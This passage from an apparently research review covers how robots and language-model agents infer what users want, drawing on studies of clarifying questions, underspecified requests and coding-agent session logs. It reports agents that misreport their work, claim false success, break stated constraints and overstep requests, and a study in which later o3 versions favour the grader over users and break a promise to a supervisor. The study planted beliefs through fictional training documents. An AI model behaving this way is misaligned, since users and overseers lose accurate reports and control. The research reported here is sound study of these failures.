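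On some of the hardest tasks, RECAP more than doubled how much work the robot completed in a given time and roughly halved its failure rate. Halving failures could double output only if the robot had originally failed at least two-thirds of the time, so much of the gain probably came from working faster. The operators were experts here too, and the instruction already specified the task. The corrections helped the robot do a known task better, which is a different problem from finding out what a user wants.

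Corrections also make success rates harder to interpret. If an operator steps in whenever the robot is about to drop something, the robot may rarely fail in training and still fail often when left alone. *ReF-HIL* (2026) therefore also tests final policies without human help. Its robot arm learned five tasks, including precise assembly and handling soft objects, each from 20 successful demonstrations followed by practice with corrections. The operator made these corrections with a SpaceMouse, a controller that can move and turn the robot's hand in any direction. The study also measured how much the operator intervened. This is a useful measure of effort, but it varies between operators because a nervous one will step in earlier than a patient one.

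Newer methods try to make better use of the operator's time. *Semantics-to-Contact* (2026) describes one that requests help based on how uncertain the robot's policy is, and another that uses corrections to teach the robot to recover from mistakes in long tasks. Both would help an untrained user, because knowing when to step in takes skill.

For now, the choice is between two kinds of human effort. HuGE's physical robot needed about ten minutes of simple answers but 6 to 30 hours of practice, while HIL-SERL needed at most 2.5 hours of practice but someone skilled at the controls throughout. The tasks differed, so these figures do not show which method is more efficient. Someone at home could more easily give the ten minutes of answers, but the robot would have to be safe to leave practising overnight, and someone or something would have to put everything back in place after each attempt,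 as a purpose-built mechanism did in the HuGE experiments.

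## Evidence from language-model agents given everyday instructions

A general language-model agent is a large language model connected to tools, so it can search the web, edit files or run programs. A user gives it a task by typing a request, without the comparisons that HuGE needed or the skilled corrections that HIL-SERL needed. The model learned most of what it needs in earlier training, so it can start a new task with no extra practice and almost no feedback. The request only has to select behaviour that the model can already produce.

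A one-sentence instruction leaves most of an agent's behaviour unspecified, and the agent fills in the rest. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) describes an Asian student who asked an image tool, Playground AI, to make a headshot more professional. The tool lightened the student's skin and changed the eyes to blue, which few people would think to rule out in advance.

### One request, worked through

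Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, give the example of a travel assistant asked to "Plan a 7-day China trip for me in July". The user states the length, country and month, and implies that one person is travelling. The assistant replies with a route from Beijing through Xi'an to Shanghai, which is already a guess about what the user would enjoy.

Suppose the agent can also make bookings. The table lists some assumptions it must make, with invented figures for how likely each is to be wrong and what a mistake would cost.

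| Left unsaid | Likely assumption | Chance it is wrong | Cost if wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the plan | a list of days | 20% | $1 | $0.20 |
| Interests | famous sights | 40% | $50 | $20 |
| Heat and heavy rain | outdoor days are fine | 30% | $100 | $30 |
| Right to enter | the traveller needs no visa | 10% | $2,000 | $200 |
| Permission to pay | non-refundable tickets are fine | 20% | $1,500 | $300 |

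If answering a question takes a dollar's worth of the user's time, the agent should ask whenever the expected cost of guessing is more than a dollar, much as in an assistance game. It should therefore guess the layout but ask about the visa, even though the visa assumption is the least likely to be wrong. The agent can look up the entry rules and the July weather itself, but only the user knows which passport they hold. A wrong route in a draft takes one more message to fix, whereas the same mistake could cost hundreds of dollars once the agent has paid for the trains.

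### How well models guess

Yang and colleagues measured how often models correctly guess requirements that a prompt leaves out. They collected 20 plausible requirements for each of three tasks: giving travel advice, explaining code and describing products. Each prompt stated ten of the requirements for its task, and the researchers checked whether the replies also met the other ten. In 41.1% of cases, a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time.

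The models were good at guessing format, such as starting with a summary (70.7%), and much worse at guessing requirements that apply only in some circumstances, such as warning about the weather (22.9%). In the China example, the assumptions that would do the most harm if wrong are mostly of the second kind. When a developer updated a model, large drops in performance were almost twice as common for unstated requirements as for stated ones. An assistant that always mentioned visas may therefore stop doing so after an update, even though the user's wording hasn't changed.

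Writing every requirement into the prompt did not solve the problem, because the models followed each instruction less reliably as the list grew. The models dated from 2024 and early 2025, and the prompts were the kind that developers write for products. Yang and colleagues consider the problem less serious for ordinary users, who can keep trying until they get one good reply. That is reasonable when an agent only writes an itinerary, but less so when it also buys the tickets, because trying again does not undo the purchase.

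### Asking instead of guessing

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents can recover missing information by asking questions. They had a language model shorten 500 reports of real software faults, removing details such as error messages. Agents then tried to fix each fault given the full report, the short report, or the short report and instructions to question a simulated user who had the full report.

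Asking questions helped every model significantly. Claude Sonnet 4 did 89% as well as it had with the full report, while Llama 3.1 70B reached only 54% of its own full-report result. The simulated user was more cooperative than many people would be. It also knew which files needed changing, which someone who can't program would not know.

When the agents could choose whether to ask questions, they had trouble telling complete reports from shortened ones. The next table applies their error rates to a hypothetical batch of 100 requests, 20 of them incomplete.

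| Model and instruction | Incomplete requests it asks about (of 20) | Complete requests it asks about (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 Coder, any instruction | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, told it may ask | 11 | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, told that asking is critical | 16 | 2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told to check that it has everything | 18 | 76 |

Llama catches more incomplete requests than the other models, but only because it asks nearly every user a question. A user who gets 76 pointless interruptions will probably stop reading them carefully. Some newer tests therefore take into account how many questions an agent asks. *LHAW* (2026) measures the improvement in performance per question, and *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) describes a benchmark, HiL-Bench, that penalises agents for asking too much and for failing to ask when they should.

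The content of the questions also matters. Claude Sonnet 4 explored the code first and asked about four questions per fault, mostly about how the software should behave. Qwen 3 Coder, when forced to ask, needed six questions to get about as much information. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about details of the code that a user might not know. A shop owner, for example, can say what should happen when a customer presses a button, but not which function handles the press.

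### A missing rule is harder to notice than a missing goal

The most detailed results for more recent models come from *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026). They wrote complete requests for 48 computer tasks, such as setting who may open a folder, then created versions in which the goal, the context or the constraints were vague or missing. Five models from the GPT-5.6, DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.3 families attempted every version, each with four harnesses (the software around a model that supplies its information and runs its tools). The table shows the average results when information was missing rather than vague.

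| Missing from the request | Task completed | Constraints respected | Both | Both, if someone had answered the agents' questions (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 36.6% |
| Context, such as which data to use | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 29.1% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2% |

Nobody replied to the agents' questions in these runs. For the last column, Huang and colleagues took every run in which the agent asked a question and replaced its result with that agent's average result on the complete request. This estimate is optimistic because it assumes that one question would recover all the missing information.

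Even so, questions would hardly help with missing constraints, because the agents seldom asked about them. An estimated gain of 3.2 points, when a complete request succeeds 76.5% of the time, implies that agents asked in only about 4% of these runs. Agents can notice a missing goal, but they can finish a task without knowing about a prohibition, so they have no obvious reason to stop and ask. The tasks also included tools that opened protected files, so the 4.7% is probably higher than the rate at which agents would break an unstated rule in everyday use. It would still be sensible for the traveller to begin with "don't pay for anything yet", as Huang and colleagues advise users to state first what the agent may do and which data it may use.

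How often agents asked questions depended heavily on the harness. With the NullClaw harness, they asked in 26.6% of the runs with incomplete requests, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% for the other three. The two GPT models ranked highest when the request was complete but lowest when it was not, so a user who chooses an agent by its score on fully specified tasks could end up with one that does poorly on incomplete requests.

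### What users correct in real sessions

In these tests the researchers knew what was missing. Session logs show what happens when real people write the requests, and most public logs come from programming. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had installed a logging tool and agreed to share the logs. Its researchers are at Stanford and do not sell an agent.

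In the sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on 50.2% of prompts. The agent stopped to ask for clarification in about 3% of turns, much less often than Anthropic had reported in an earlier study of its logs. Users therefore seem to supply most of the missing information by correcting the agent after it has guessed.

A language model that rated the sessions gave 87.5% of them at least 50 out of 100, so the objections don't mean that half the work failed. Many people also prefer to start with a rough request and refine it once they see a result. Sessions contained about 13 prompts on average, so if the Claude Code rate is typical, a session would include six or seven objections or interruptions. This is far fewer than the hundreds of comparisons a reward model needs, but the user still gives feedback on the task, later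 and in words.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied why users object, using 20,574 sessions. More than a quarter of these came from an earlier release of SWE-chat, so the two studies are not fully separate evidence. The researchers used a language model to find 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or complained about it, and to label each episode with one or more descriptions.

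| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke a constraint that the developer had stated | 38% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27% |
| Misreported its own work, for example by claiming success | 23% |
| Wrote faulty code | 18% |
| Misdiagnosed the problem | 12% |
| Did more than the developer had asked | 10% |

Tang and colleagues traced 15% of all episodes to an incomplete or unclear instruction, and 44% of those in which the agent misread the developer. In one episode, a developer asked for "pagination", meaning numbered pages, and got a page that scrolls forever. These shares are rough, because the model's judgement of the cause matched the human experts' only 72% of the time. Even so, clearer, more complete instructions would prevent only some of the trouble, since the most common complaint concerned rules the developer had already given.

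Most of the episodes (90.5%) wasted effort and reduced trust but didn't damage anything. But when the log recorded how a problem was resolved, the agent had usually fixed it only after the developer objected. Complaints became less frequent between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of them were about broken constraints and false reports. False reports are a particular problem for people who can't read code, because the agent's account may be their only evidence.

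### People who do not program for a living

Both of those collections come from people who keep code in public repositories, so they provide little evidence about non-programmers. The largest comparison is Anthropic's study of its own product, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from 235,000 people. A language model inferred each user's occupation from the session where it could, and judged whether the user had achieved their goal.

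In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations achieved verified success 34% of the time, compared with 29% for people in other occupations. Success counted as verified if the log contained firm evidence of it, such as a passing test or explicit confirmation from the user. Under the looser standard of at least partial success, the figures were 89% and 88%.

Knowledge of the task made a larger difference. The study rated users on how well they knew the task at hand, so an accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a script must enforce counts as an expert, while a senior engineer asking a first question about an unfamiliar language counts as a novice. Sessions with novices reached verified success 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for users rated intermediate or higher. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without any code 19% of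 the time, and everyone else 5% to 7%. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it, which helps explain why knowing the subject mattered more than knowing how to program.

This is encouraging for the night watchman who understands patrols but not reward functions. However, occupation is a poor measure of programming skill, since many scientists and financial analysts write code. The comparison also leaves out people who never tried a coding agent because the idea put them off. Expertise and success are hard to separate, because models inferred both from the same transcript, and a user whose session goes badly may look less expert. Anthropic compared sessions of similar kinds and values, which accounts for some differences between users but doesn't solve this problem. No independent study covered here has repeated the comparison.

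### What training does to the gap

Developers can train models to ask better questions. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that instructing models without training them made them either question every request or ask questions too vague to help. Their training method gives one reward for asking only when a request is ambiguous. A second reward depends on how much the user's answer raises the probability that a fixed reference model assigns to the correct solution. An agent trained with a different method, *CLEAT* (2026), asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and was right about whether to ask 83.95% of the time.

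Other training may pull models away from the user. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores a model's answers, and the model can learn to aim for whatever the grader rewards. This is hard to detect while the grader and the user want the same thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what models believed:

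1. They wrote thousands of fictional articles, memos and manuals in which the grader prefers one harmless style of code and users prefer another, and trained a copy of the model on them.
2. They trained a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
3. They gave both copies ordinary coding tasks and compared the styles they used.

A model that follows users should switch style between the two copies in the opposite direction from a model that follows the grader. The opposite preferences matter because a model told only about the grader's taste might reasonably assume that users share it. The researchers put the preferences in training documents instead of the prompt because a model might recognise such a prompt as a test.

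They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single training run. On average across 14 sets of tasks, later versions sided more with the grader when it conflicted with users or with OpenAI's leadership. The balance changed comparatively little when the documents set users against the leadership, so the models had not simply become more responsive to every kind of preference.

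Another test of the model, this time for honesty, required it to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, although it needed the tool to finish the task. The last column below gives the difference in log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which accounts for rates close to 0 or 100% having little room to move.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewards finishing | Broke it when the grader rewards honesty | Difference in log-odds |
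|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

In both conditions, OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader rewarded, so the late version mostly did what it believed would score well. The same method gave sensible results on models whose loyalties the researchers had set, with one exception. A model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

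The result comes from one training run, without the safety training that a released model receives, and mostly from short programming tasks. The increase was clear on some sets of tasks and uncertain on others. Training on the documents could also have changed the models in unintended ways. The experiment is good evidence that reinforcement learning can weaken the influence of users' wishes, but it doesn't show how strong this tendency is in current products.

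It also did not use incomplete requests. If the tendency carries over, an agent might fill a gap with whatever graders usually reward, such as a finished task and a confident report. Tang and colleagues suggest a similar explanation, which their logs cannot test, for the growing share of broken constraints and false reports. They suggest that it is easier to check during training whether code runs than whether the agent followed a developer's wishes.

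### Errors that nobody reports

Logs record complaints, and users can complain only about mistakes they notice. Suppose an agent makes 40 mistakes for a group of experts, who notice three-quarters of them, and 80 for a group of novices, who notice a quarter. If users report every mistake they notice, the logs will contain 30 complaints from the experts and 20 from the novices, so the agent will seem to serve the novices better.

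In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) tried to measure how often users don't complain when an AI fails. They used a language model to examine 100,000 ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024, and it detected some kind of failure in 63% of them. In 79% of those failures, the user gave no sign that anything was wrong. Some users had accepted a confident wrong answer, and others had received a plausible answer to a question they hadn't meant to ask.

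The 79% overstates how often people are fooled, because most of the conversations contained only one user message, and those users may have noticed the problem and left. Among longer conversations the figure was 50%. Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the old single-message requests to newer models. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were again invisible. The fall is informative, but the invisibility of the remaining failures was almost certain, because no user saw the new replies. Visible failures were most strongly associated with software development, where users can often check the answer.

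Users miss some errors even there. Baumann and colleagues used a program to check users' saved code for security weaknesses. It found 0.47 new weaknesses per 1,000 lines where the agent had written more than 99% of the code, compared with 0.12 where people had written all of it. Users objected about equally often whether the agent had written all, some or none of the code, so their objections did not reflect this difference. Programs like this one raise false alarms, though, and the projects may have differed in other ways.
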